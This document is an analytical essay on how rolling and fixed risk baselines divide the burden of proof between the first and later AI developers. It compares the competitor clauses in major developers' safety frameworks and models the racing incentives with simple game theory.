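# How rolling risk baselines divide the burden of proof between the first AI developer and those that follow

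## What a rolling baseline is and who carries the burden under it

A developer that uses a rolling baseline judges a new artificial intelligence (AI) model by how much danger it adds to the world as it is on release day, with rivals' models already in it. A developer that uses a fixed baseline compares every model with the same world, such as the world of 2023. The choice of baseline determines who has to prove what. Under a rolling baseline, the first company to release a model that can talk an amateur through making a pathogen has to answer for all of the added danger. A company that releases an equally capable model six months later can argue that its own adds little because the earlier one is already available.

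### Frameworks, thresholds and safeguards

Developers make these comparisons under safety frameworks, the policies they publish for severe risks from their most capable models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its Responsible Scaling Policy a "voluntary framework" for catastrophic risks. It released the first version in September 2023, and version 3.4 took effect in July 2026. Other companies followed, and at a 2024 summit in South Korea, sixteen companies promised to set out the points at which severe risks would become intolerable (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, 2024).

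The core of a typical framework is an if-then rule. The "if" is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer has promised stronger safeguards. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large developers, gives one for biology, which a model reaches if it significantly enables non-experts to create biological threats, compared with other baseline resources. The "then" is a set of safeguards, which are measures that limit misuse, theft or harmful behaviour, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with a pathogen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes one such rule. If a developer finds that its model can meaningfully help novices make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, it tightens security, restricts deployment and monitors use in real time.

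A baseline can enter such a rule in two places. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) separates the question of whether a model has a dangerous ability from the later question of whether the developer can acceptably release it with its safeguards in place. On the first question, a developer may decide that its model offers nothing beyond a search engine and so doesn't reach the threshold. On the second, it may accept that the model is over the threshold but argue that strong safeguards would achieve little, because a rival's model does the same things without them. A company can use a fixed baseline for one decision and a rolling one for the other.

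### Absolute and marginal risk

Absolute risk is the total risk, with nothing subtracted for what others have done. Older industries often limit it directly. Koessler and colleagues give the example of US aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. A plane maker has to meet that limit regardless of how often other makers' planes crash.

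Marginal risk is the difference between the risk with a given model and the risk in a chosen comparison world. A company that releases a model might, for instance, accept a 0.01% rise in the chance that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) gives a practical reason why AI developers rely on marginal figures. Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on context, so nobody can estimate the total risk with much confidence, but a comparison can be informative even when both underlying probabilities are uncertain.

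A marginal figure suits dangers that AI makes worse, like cyberattacks, better than dangers that AI creates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) makes an exception for loss-of-control scenarios because they have no "before" figure to start from. The increase also has to be measured in absolute terms, not as a proportion of the existing risk. Koessler and colleagues give the example that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

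The terminology in this area is confusing. The Frontier Model Forum contrasts "static historical standards" with "marginal risk assessments", but a developer that compares its model with the world of 2023 is also measuring marginal risk. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) uses clearer labels. Its "pre-AI" baseline excludes modern AI systems, while its "post-AI" baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. The paper's review of developers' policies found that companies did not consistently specify which baseline they meant.

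### Which comparison points roll

Williams and colleagues list four things a developer might compare a new model with: human performance, the state of the world at some past date, the developer's own previous model, and a competitor's model.

A baseline set at a past date is fixed. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* uses a similar fixed baseline, a world without language models. Its procedure starts from a scenario such as a cyberattack and estimates the likelihood of each step from historical rates, incident reports and expert review, as if language models did not exist. It then works out what the models add. A rival's new release does not change this baseline.

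Human performance can also be a fixed baseline, provided the tools people may use stay the same. Uplift studies compare a group that has the AI model with a group that lacks it. The baseline stays fixed if the comparison group has only a library and a search engine, but if its members may use any chatbot on the market, the baseline rolls as new ones are released, and "human" no longer describes it very well. The phrase "other baseline resources" in the Forum's biology threshold can be read either way.

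When the baseline is a developer's own previous model, the developer controls how fast it moves and could raise it with each release, whatever its rivals do. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects to this practice particularly for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, because a developer cannot recall such a model after release.

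A baseline set by competitors' models shifts as companies across the industry release new ones. This is the comparison that separates first movers, who are the first to release a model with a given dangerous capability, from followers, who release one with the same capability later. A follower does not control its own baseline. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises Microsoft for taking account of open-weight models already available, because this makes its risk assessment depend on how much risk other companies will tolerate. By Williams and colleagues' count, at least six of the thirteen organisations with published frameworks had referred to competitors' models in some way by October 2025.

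Koessler and colleagues also raise the possibility of counting models that competitors are only expected to release. The baseline would then shift before those releases happened, and they worry that each company could behave recklessly partly because it assumed the others would.

A rolling baseline can become stricter over time. The European transport principle GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", bars a new system from introducing more risk than the existing state of the art. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) mentions it as a concept related to marginal risk in AI. As trains get safer, the standard for new ones rises. The post-AI baseline loosens instead, because its reference point is the most dangerous thing available.

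### Developers A, B and C

This example uses invented numbers to show how the burden moves. Suppose the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack is 1.0% when no model has a certain dangerous capability, and a developer may release a model only if it raises that chance by no more than 0.2 percentage points.

Developer A is first. Without safeguards, its model would raise the chance to 1.5%, an increase of 0.5 points, so it fails the test. To pass, A would need safeguards that remove at least three-fifths of the added risk. A releases the model without safeguards anyway. It may never have adopted the test, or it may have adopted it and ignored the result. Ignoring the result would not be hard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that outside checks on whether developers follow their frameworks were limited and that there were no standardised external audits.

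Developer B then finishes an equal model, also without safeguards. Under a rolling baseline, B starts from 1.5%, which already includes the risk from A's model. B's model raises the chance to 1.55%, an increase of 0.05 percentage points, so it passes. Developer C has an equal model too, but has spent a year building safeguards for it. C also passes, and would have passed without the safeguards.

| Model | Rolling baseline | Fixed baseline (no model has the capability) |
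|---|---|---|
| A, unguarded | 1.0% to 1.5%: fails | 1.0% to 1.5%: fails |
| B, unguarded | 1.5% to 1.55%: passes | 1.0% to 1.5%: fails |
| C, guarded | passes, with or without its safeguards | passes if its safeguards keep the increase within 0.2 points |

The fixed column assesses each model as if it alone were added to a world with 1.0% risk. One could instead subtract 1.0% from the total risk after each release. B, whose release brings the total to 1.55%, would still fail, by a slightly wider margin. But C would fail too, however good its safeguards, because A and B would already have exceeded the 0.2-point allowance. The table's method is more favorable to careful latecomers, but it doesn't cap the total risk if many developers each add their permitted 0.2 points.

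A rolling baseline relieves later developers of the burden only once someone releases an unguarded model. Suppose A had built its safeguards and come in at exactly 1.2%. B's unguarded model would still raise the chance to 1.5% or more, at least 0.3 points above the new baseline, so B would fail unless it built safeguards too. If the first developer is careful, most of the duty stays in place for those that follow.

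The relief may also be temporary. If A's model runs only on A's own servers, A can later withdraw it or add safeguards. The baseline should then fall back towards 1.0%, and B's model, which passed when it added 0.05 points, would add close to 0.5 points. Nobody will notice unless B repeats the test. If A has published the weights, it cannot reverse the release this way.

B still has to prove something, but more about A's model than its own. According to Williams and colleagues, B has to establish that A's model has crossed the capability threshold, that it lacks equivalent safeguards, and that weaker safeguards on B's side would not meaningfully raise the total risk. A would have had to show that its own safeguards work, on a model it could inspect from the inside, whereas B may have to rely on little more than A's publications and whatever tests outsiders can run.

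*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, explicitly grades the burden by how an open-weight release compares with the best closed models. A release that exceeds the closed frontier warrants the most intensive evaluation, a third-party audit and continuous monitoring afterwards. One at parity gets standardised evaluation and shared safety guidance, and one well below the frontier needs only lighter measures. The baseline is rolling because open models move down the tiers as closed developers advance. The framework also sets red lines, and a model that crosses one stays unreleased pending re-evaluation, whatever its tier. The tiers compare capability, however, and an open model that can be stripped of its safeguards poses more risk than an equally capable closed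 model behind filters.

### Three claims about the rule

Critics of rolling baselines tend to treat three complaints as one: that the rule rewards speed, that it penalises careful developers who arrive late, and that one release permits the rest. One can be true without the others, and each needs different evidence.

The claim that the rule rewards speed seems to conflict with the example, in which A was the fastest developer and the only one to fail. A developer that obeyed its own test would have some reason to let another company release first. Speed benefits A only if it can release despite failing, or has no test to fail, and then keeps the customers it won by being early. The claim therefore depends partly on enforcement and partly on how much a head start is worth, and the definition of the baseline doesn't determine either.

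The complaint that the rule penalises careful latecomers such as C makes sense only in comparison with a fixed baseline that A and B actually obeyed, under which they too would have had to stop and build safeguards. C is probably worse off than it would have been under that alternative, though Williams and colleagues point out that a reputation for safety can itself attract customers, partners and staff. The rule itself relieves C of a duty, since C could switch its safeguards off tomorrow and still pass. C's losses are commercial. It lost a year in which A and B were signing up customers, it paid to build the safeguards, and if it keeps them it will also pay for the extra computing power needed to filter what goes into and comes out of its model. The rule imposes none of these losses, and C would have suffered them with no rule at all. Nor do they come from lateness alone, since B was also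 late and did better out of the test than anyone.

The example most directly supports the claim that one release permits the rest, since A's release turned B's failing model into a passing one. Williams and colleagues describe the worry as a single "defector" whose conduct becomes the industry standard. But A's release only permits others to match what A's model can do. A follower with a more capable model is a first mover for the difference, and A's lapse in biology doesn't excuse anyone in cybersecurity. B's pass also depends on its model adding only 0.05 points. If it added 0.25, because it gave the capability to people who would never have found A's model, B would fail on a rolling baseline too.

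The LessWrong forum post *marginal risk is bs* uses an analogy to argue a moral version of the permission claim. A laboratory whose poor security carries a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic does not become blameless when it learns that a second laboratory is just as careless. The argument is about whether A's release *ought* to excuse B, and whether B acts on that excuse is a separate, factual question. B might keep its safeguards because its customers want them, or because it fears a lawsuit. A company that recognised a risk, adopted safeguards against it and then weakened them because a rival did so will find it hard to argue in court that the harm was unforeseeable.

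## What company safety frameworks say about competitors' models

Many developers have published what they would do in B's position. Williams and colleagues found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all refer, openly or by implication, to competitors' models in their safety frameworks. They reported no such reference for the other seven organisations with frameworks in October 2025: xAI, Nvidia, Cohere, Magic, Naver, G42 and Shanghai AI Lab. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve of these thirteen organisations, leaving out Shanghai AI Lab.

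The six companies' frameworks differ considerably in how much they take competitors' models into account. OpenAI has a competitor clause, which lets a developer change its safeguards in response to a rival's actions, and Anthropic had one until February 2026. Google DeepMind treats rivals' models as one consideration among several. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon make the comparison with other models earlier, when they define what counts as dangerous.

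These clauses use words like "could" and "might", and they are evidence only of what a company has permitted itself to do. A developer may have a clause and never use it, or have no clause and drop a safeguard without telling anyone. Finding out whether any company has acted on its clause would require examining its actual releases.

### OpenAI's four conditions

The first version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from 2023, had no competitor clause. OpenAI added one in April 2025 under the heading "Marginal risk". It applies when another developer builds or releases a system with "High" or "Critical" capability, the framework's two threshold levels, without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI may then adjust the safeguards it requires, but only in that area of capability.

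OpenAI sets four conditions for adjusting its safety requirements in response to a rival's model. It must rigorously confirm that the situation has changed, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. In the full clause, which Williams and colleagues reproduce, OpenAI also promises to share information supporting its claim that its safeguards are more protective.

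If OpenAI were B in the earlier example, its baseline would be the 1.5% chance of an attack after A released its unguarded model, because the clause describes a rival's release as one that could "significantly increase the baseline risk of severe harm". The clause gives no figure for what counts as a meaningful increase, so OpenAI would have to decide whether a further 0.05 percentage points qualified.

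The requirement to stay more protective than the rival would add very little in this case, because A has no safeguards and almost any filter would satisfy it. It matters more when A's safeguards are decent but a bit weaker than B's, because B could then weaken its own only part of the way to A's level. It also rules out a spiral in which each developer undercuts the last, but the whole industry could still settle just above the level of its least careful member.

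Someone also has to be able to tell which safeguards are stronger. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls OpenAI's standard for High capability "super vague" and says it is unclear what level of assurance would be enough. If outsiders can't tell what the standard normally requires, they will struggle to check whether OpenAI has relaxed it only as far as promised.

OpenAI's summary of the trigger mentions only a rival that *releases* a high-risk system, but the clause itself also covers a rival that only develops one. An unreleased model gives outside attackers little help unless someone steals it, so OpenAI should find it harder to show, as the clause still requires, that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully add to the risk.

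OpenAI published a second document, its Frontier Governance Framework, in May 2026 to explain how its practices fit Californian and European rules. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

### Google DeepMind's shifting wording

Google DeepMind has changed what its framework says about competitors more than once. The first version, in May 2024, said nothing about them. In February 2025 it added that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether organisations across the field adopted similar ones. Taken literally, this made the whole framework conditional. Williams and colleagues report that it deleted that line in September 2025. It kept a narrower provision that let it adjust the recommended security for a model not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security.

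Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026), rivals' models also affect the decision to release a model. Once a model has reached a threshold for misuse, the company must decide whether the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable, based partly on the capabilities and safeguards of other public models. The company reasons, almost exactly as B does, that if those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low".

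The passage contains none of OpenAI's conditions. In it, Google DeepMind does not promise to confirm the rival's weakness, announce that it relied on that weakness, or stay ahead of the rival. However, rivals' models are one item in a list that also includes how well the safeguards work, how widely the company will release the model and how often similar harms have occurred, so a careless rival would not settle the matter alone.

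Google DeepMind leaves other companies' models out of the corresponding list for systems that could automate AI research, and doesn't explain why. One plausible reason is that a terrorist can use whichever model has the weakest safeguards, but other companies' releases don't affect whether a system misbehaves inside Google's own laboratories.

For security, by contrast, the company may accept its protection of a model's weights as adequate for both kinds of danger if it matches or exceeds what other developers apply to similar models. This test is easy to meet if those developers have lax security. However, the same update raised the recommended standard. It added measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, according to a newsletter summary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

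### Thresholds a follower may never reach

Meta's approach is more lenient toward followers than either of these. Its first Frontier AI Framework, of February 2025, set its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" one of a set of catastrophic scenarios. A model reaches the critical level only if the scenario "would not occur without this particular model", a condition lawyers call a but-for test.

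Under Meta's test, A's model is critical because nobody could get this kind of help with an attack before its release. B's equally capable model isn't critical, because an attacker who can't use it can use A's instead. B therefore never reaches the threshold, and the question of which safeguards it may lower doesn't come up. B would have nothing to announce, whereas OpenAI in its place would have to make a public statement.

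Taken literally, the test then clears A as well. Once B's model is out, the attack could happen with either model alone, so neither uniquely enables it. Yet the attack is possible only because the two companies released their models. Williams and colleagues describe the same pattern in asbestos litigation. A worker has spent a career at five mines, and exposure at any two of them is enough to cause the cancer. Every owner can truthfully argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but some courts still hold each of them liable.

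Meta may not apply its test so mechanically. An assessor could treat "this particular model" as shorthand for models of this kind, and Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice. They also noted that Meta weighs benefits as well as risks for models below the critical level, which may incline it to release them with fewer safeguards. Other developers, they added, could then point to Meta's model when they assess their own.

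Microsoft's framework, also from February 2025, takes into account the "marginal capability uplift" a model gives beyond available tools and information, including open-weight models. Microsoft uses this to help decide whether a model has a dangerous capability and at what level. Open-weight models are at least a lasting point of comparison, since their developers cannot recall them.

Amazon's framework is the weakest of the six cases. Its test is whether a model gives material "uplift" beyond public research or existing tools, "such as internet search", and the wording is the same for cyberattacks as for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The baseline rolls if existing tools include rivals' chatbots, but hardly moves if Amazon means search engines and textbooks. Williams and colleagues say only that the phrase might include other models.

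### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic's policy has the longest history. The first version, from September 2023, let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a "clearly bad actor" was developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and AI itself would help to stop it. Even then, Anthropic would act only in consultation with government authorities. The exception was for defence, so a merely careless rival would not have triggered it. Anthropic did not base the exception on how much the company itself would add to the risk.

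In October 2024 Anthropic adopted a much broader clause that, unlike the earlier one, rested on marginal risk. If another developer had passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because the increase in risk attributable to Anthropic would be small. Instead of consulting, Anthropic would acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and put significant effort into persuading the US government to act. It did not promise to stay more protective than the other developer, a commitment OpenAI made six months later.

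The clause was still an exception to a strict rule. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version to contain the clause, opens with a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk below acceptable levels. To use the exception, Anthropic would have had to identify a rival that was failing to meet an equivalent commitment.

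### The rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic dropped the strict rule when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace of the field and the careful ones could no longer do safety research. It adds that this has not happened yet but seems likely enough to prepare for. It describes its old policy as a promise to keep absolute risk acceptable "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". That description isn't quite accurate, because the 2024 clause was about what other developers did.

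Anthropic now keeps two lists. The first contains its own plans, which it expects to carry out regardless of what other companies do. The second contains more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The two lists differ little on the risk of AI helping people with known chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic expects to meet both there.

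The industry recommendation and Anthropic's own plan begin to differ for more capable models. For systems that could help a well-funded team design *novel* weapons, the recommendation would probably mean security at about the fourth of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND. Even a well-resourced attacker should then be unlikely to cause a catastrophe with a stolen model. Anthropic itself plans to extend protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more uses, and to advise policymakers on detecting and responding to the threat.

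Version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework, which the company still listed as current on 2 December 2026, uses a fixed baseline for its novel-weapons threshold. A model crosses the threshold if a well-funded team could use the model for work that would "otherwise" require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A footnote to "otherwise" gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. B's model therefore crosses the threshold even if A's equally capable model can already replace the specialist. Meta's test would have allowed B's model in that case.

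Crossing the threshold doesn't by itself block a release, however, and at the next step the baseline can roll. Every three to six months Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, in which it explains whether and why the benefits of its models justify their risks. It may argue there that its own systems pose relatively little risk, given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If it relies even partly on that argument, and has found that the absolute risk from AI systems like its own is high across the industry, it must also address four things:

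- how its models and safeguards, present and future, compare with those of relevant competitors
- how that comparison affected its assessment
- what benefits, if any, come from keeping its existing models or advancing the frontier
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve the report and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees who can appoint board members. If marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report.

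These rules cover disclosure and sign-off but don't limit how much risk Anthropic may add. OpenAI's clause does set a limit, though a loosely worded one. A reader who doubts that marginal risk can be measured well might still prefer Anthropic's method, which at least identifies who must answer for the decision. But Anthropic itself judges how large a role the argument played, and the approval is for a periodic report rather than for each new model.

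Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if it thinks its marginal contribution is limited. If B had made the same promise in the earlier example, it would have had to publish the 1.55% along with the 0.05 percentage points.

### When Anthropic would have to wait

In Appendix A of the policy, Anthropic makes three commitments that depend on its competitors. Two concern "highly capable" models, meaning models that cross the threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic considers that threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of such automation, and looks set to accelerate further.

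The first commitment applies if Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon follow. Anthropic will then delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

The policy gives no figure for a significant lead. Suppose it means more than three months, and Anthropic is nine months ahead. If Anthropic stops work completely and its nearest rival doesn't, the lead falls to three months after half a year, and the duty lapses whether or not the safeguards are ready. A developer only two months ahead would never have had the duty. But that developer is still a first mover, and if it releases a model without safeguards, its followers can pass a rolling test they would otherwise have failed.

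The second commitment applies when Anthropic has "strong evidence" that *all* competitors that have highly capable models, or are about to have them, can argue convincingly that they have contained catastrophic risk. If even one of these competitors cannot, the commitment does not apply. When it does apply, Anthropic will match or exceed the competitors' overall risk reduction, and will delay until it can. This is a rolling baseline that tightens, like the European rule for trains.

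Under the third, if a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it. Anthropic does not promise to delay anything in the meantime.

Neither duty to delay applies when several developers are close together and at least one has weak safeguards, which is the case that most worries critics of rolling baselines. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases the appendix doesn't cover. It amended the policy in April 2026 to make clear that it remains free to pause in those cases, but the policy doesn't require it to.

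The rewrite also moved the burden of proof. Before February 2026, the high standard applied unless Anthropic could show that a rival was careless. Under Appendix A, Anthropic must delay to meet a high standard only if it has good evidence that its rivals are careful or far behind. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its best judgment. Poor information about rivals, which used to be a reason to keep the safeguards, can now mean that neither duty to delay takes effect.

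These provisions may soon matter. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic said it had met the threshold for automated research, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had published an assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this conclusion uncertain. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already met the threshold. According to Zinner, however, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

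Appendix A covers models that Anthropic "will imminently develop" as well as those it already has, so a forecast alone could trigger the appendix. Whether Anthropic then had to wait would depend on how close its competitors were and how well they guarded their own models. In the filing, Anthropic said only that it was still evaluating the implications.

### The companies' reasons and the replies

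The companies' central argument is that a safeguard on one model does little to protect people if the same help is available elsewhere. OpenAI says a rival's unguarded release would limit how far its own safeguards could reduce risk. Google DeepMind says some safeguards have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them. Neither company mentions money, and Williams and colleagues observed in 2025 that no framework openly gave competitive disadvantage as a reason, although safeguards can be expensive and slow to build. Anthropic has since come close in its rewritten framework, but it describes the loss in terms of safety research and public benefit and does not mention customers.

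Williams and colleagues reply that such provisions could lower standards across the industry, either quickly, after one company defects, or slowly. The Frontier Model Forum calls the slow process "risk creep", in which many steps that each look small add up to a larger total risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the December 2025 study of twelve frameworks, also found that such provisions could collectively weaken standards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's clause within days of its publication.

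OpenAI evidently had the same worry, because it says it would stay more protective than the rival to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety." Critics can still object that the clause depends on knowledge OpenAI may not have. Williams and colleagues found that the frameworks did not explain how a company would determine what a rival's model can do or how well it is guarded, which is difficult even for a company's own models.

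Anthropic's marginal argument treats other developers' risks as unavoidable, but its strategy assumes that it can influence those developers. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which rivals copy Anthropic's responsible practices, partly because recruits tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, considers these effects very strong. If so, rivals may also notice when Anthropic relaxes a safeguard, and a calculation that holds their behaviour constant would leave out the effects of their response.

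Amodei could answer that a company's influence on other developers depends on being near the front. Amodei writes that the Race to the Top works better for the leading company, but admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. On that view, a developer that kept every safeguard and fell far behind would lose much of its power to get others to improve theirs. The disagreement is then about how much influence a company loses by slowing down and how readily others follow when it weakens its safeguards. Settling it would take models of competition and evidence about real releases.

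The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which also produced the survey by Williams and colleagues, gives the most direct assessment of the rewrite in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. GovAI concludes that, on balance, it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make commitments it won't keep. It welcomes the new Risk Reports but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. Its main worry is that other companies may use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adopting anything adequate in return.

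Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company can be the best available option and still fall short of what the situation needs. The same point applies to any standard that measures a developer against its rivals.

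## What models of competition predict: racing, waiting or copying the least careful

Whether a rolling baseline speeds up the race between developers depends on how much a developer gains by going first and how heavy the safety burden is. A model with two developers and three numbers is enough to show when the rule makes them hurry and when it makes them wait.

### Two developers and one burden

Suppose two developers have equally capable models, and each must decide whether to release now or let the other go first. The first to release earns V1 over the life of its model, and the second earns V2. V1 is usually larger, because the first developer signs up customers while it has the market to itself. The safety burden, c, is the full cost of passing the test, including building safeguards, paying auditors and losing sales in the meantime.

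Under a fixed baseline, both developers face the same test and bear the same burden, c. The first ends up with V1 − c and the second with V2 − c. If releasing is worthwhile at all, going first is better whenever V1 is greater than V2, however large c is.

Under a rolling baseline, only the first developer bears the burden of proof, c. It ends up with V1 − c while the second keeps all of V2, so going first is better only if V1 − V2 is greater than c. Suppose V1 is 100, V2 is 70 and c is 50. With a fixed baseline, both developers bear the burden, so the first nets 50 and the second 20, and both want to be first. With a rolling baseline, the first still nets 50 but the second nets 70, so both would rather be second. If c were only 20, the first would net 80 under the rolling baseline, and both would again want to be first.

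So a rolling baseline can weaken the race to be first, as long as someone enforces it. This contradicts the common claim that such a rule rewards speed. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) gives the usual account of the market, in which fierce competition pushes laboratories to sacrifice safety for the next product. In the model, that pressure is the gap between V1 and V2, and a burden that falls only on the leader counteracts it.

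The result depends heavily on the assumption that the follower bears no burden. In the earlier example, B escaped the burden only because A's model was unguarded. After a *careful* first release, the follower escapes it only under certain conditions. The rule might compare capabilities and ignore safeguards, or the burden might consist mostly of proof, such as an audit that nobody needs to repeat. The tiers that Z.AI and Concordia AI propose have some of both features.

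If the rule does count the first developer's safeguards, the follower also bears c after a guarded release. The payoffs are then 50 and 20, the same as under a fixed baseline, and the developers race with safeguards on.

### When both would rather be second

If both developers would rather follow, each waits for the other to release first, and every month without a release costs them both money. Economists call this a war of attrition. Suppose going first is worth 50, following is worth 70, and each month of waiting costs each developer 2. Waiting another month is worthwhile if the other developer has more than a 10% chance of releasing in that month, since 10% of the 20 gained by following is 2. In equilibrium, each releases at a rate of about 10% a month, which leaves the other with nothing to gain by changing its plan, and the first release comes after about five months on average.

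*Strategic Real Option Exercising and Second-mover Advantage* (Dai, Jiang and Wang, 2022) derives the general version of this rule. The rate at which a firm enters a market equals the net income it gives up by waiting, divided by what it would save by going second.

The closest published match to a burden that falls on the leader is a model of market entry that has nothing to do with AI. In its later version, *Strategic Investment under Uncertainty with First- and Second-mover Advantages* (Dai, Jiang and Wang, 2023), two identical firms choose when to enter a market whose size fluctuates at random. The first firm has the whole market until the second arrives and takes half. The paper varies the ratio of the first firm's entry cost to the second's. If the first firm's cost is no higher, the firms compete to lead once the market is large enough. With an interest rate of 4%, market growth of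 2% a year and volatility of 10%, following is better than leading at every market size once the leader's cost exceeds 1.30 times the follower's.

Suppose an ordinary AI launch costs 100 and a rolling baseline adds 40 for the first developer only. The first developer's cost is then 1.4 times the follower's, and both developers wait. If the rule adds only 20, the ratio is 1.2, and the developers race in a medium-sized market but wait in a very large one. They wait in the very large market because the follower would enter as soon as the leader did, which would make the leader's head start worthless. V1 − V2 therefore depends on the size of the market, and a boom could shrink it.

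Dai and colleagues count the delay as waste because, in their model, early entry harms nobody outside the two firms. But a few months' delay could be worthwhile for an AI model that might help someone build a weapon.

A second-mover advantage does not guarantee delay. Smirnov and Wait (2021) show in *Preemption with a second-mover advantage* that two firms can still rush to go first even when, at every date, each would earn more by following than by leading. In their model, the firms may differ from each other, and the payoffs may rise and fall more than once over time.

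### When developers judge themselves

So far the first developer has always borne the burden. Suppose instead that it bears the burden only with probability q. Its expected burden is then q times c, and going first is better if V1 − V2 is greater than that. With the same numbers as before, developers switch from waiting to racing when q drops below 0.6, because at that point the expected burden is 0.6 × 50 = 30, which equals V1 − V2.

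| Chance the burden binds (q) | First developer expects | Second developer gets | What each prefers | Average wait for the first release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50 | 70 | to follow | 5 months |
| 0.8 | 60 | 70 | to follow | 2.5 months |
| 0.6 | 70 | 70 | neither | none |
| 0.4 | 80 | 70 | to lead | none |
| 0.2 | 90 | 70 | to lead | none |

The wait gets shorter well before the developers start racing. At q = 0.8 both still want to follow, but the reward for waiting has halved, so they give in twice as fast.

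When developers assess their own models, q is probably below 1. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that safety frameworks differ in how often developers test their models and in how much margin they leave between a worrying test result and the threshold. A developer that tests rarely and leaves little margin is less likely to find that its model has crossed the threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that Microsoft had not used risk modelling to show that its thresholds keep the remaining risk at an acceptable level, so a dangerous model might pass even if Microsoft applied them honestly.

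Honest mistakes also lower q. Williams and colleagues note that a company may judge a rival's model from press releases and papers that exaggerate what it can do. A first mover that makes this mistake will think it is a follower and escape the burden, just as a company that cheats would. They add that competitive pressure could reinforce a company's tendency to overrate its own safeguards and underrate its rivals'. If so, q would fall when V1 − V2 is largest.

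The table assumes that the follower never bears the burden. Under a rule that counts safeguards, the follower bears it only if it bound the first developer and then binds the follower too. If those events are independent, the chance of both is q squared. The first developer's expected extra burden is then q(1 − q)c, which is zero at both full enforcement and no enforcement, and at most a quarter of c in between. With c at 50, the extra burden is at most 12.5, well below the gap of 30, so these developers race at every value of q.

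### A release game between two AI firms

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), a preprint labelled preliminary and incomplete, models how two competing firms decide when to release. Both start work at the same time, and their AI systems improve at a slowing rate. In the main example, the first to release takes 70% of the market and the second gets 30%. Neither firm pays for harm to the public.

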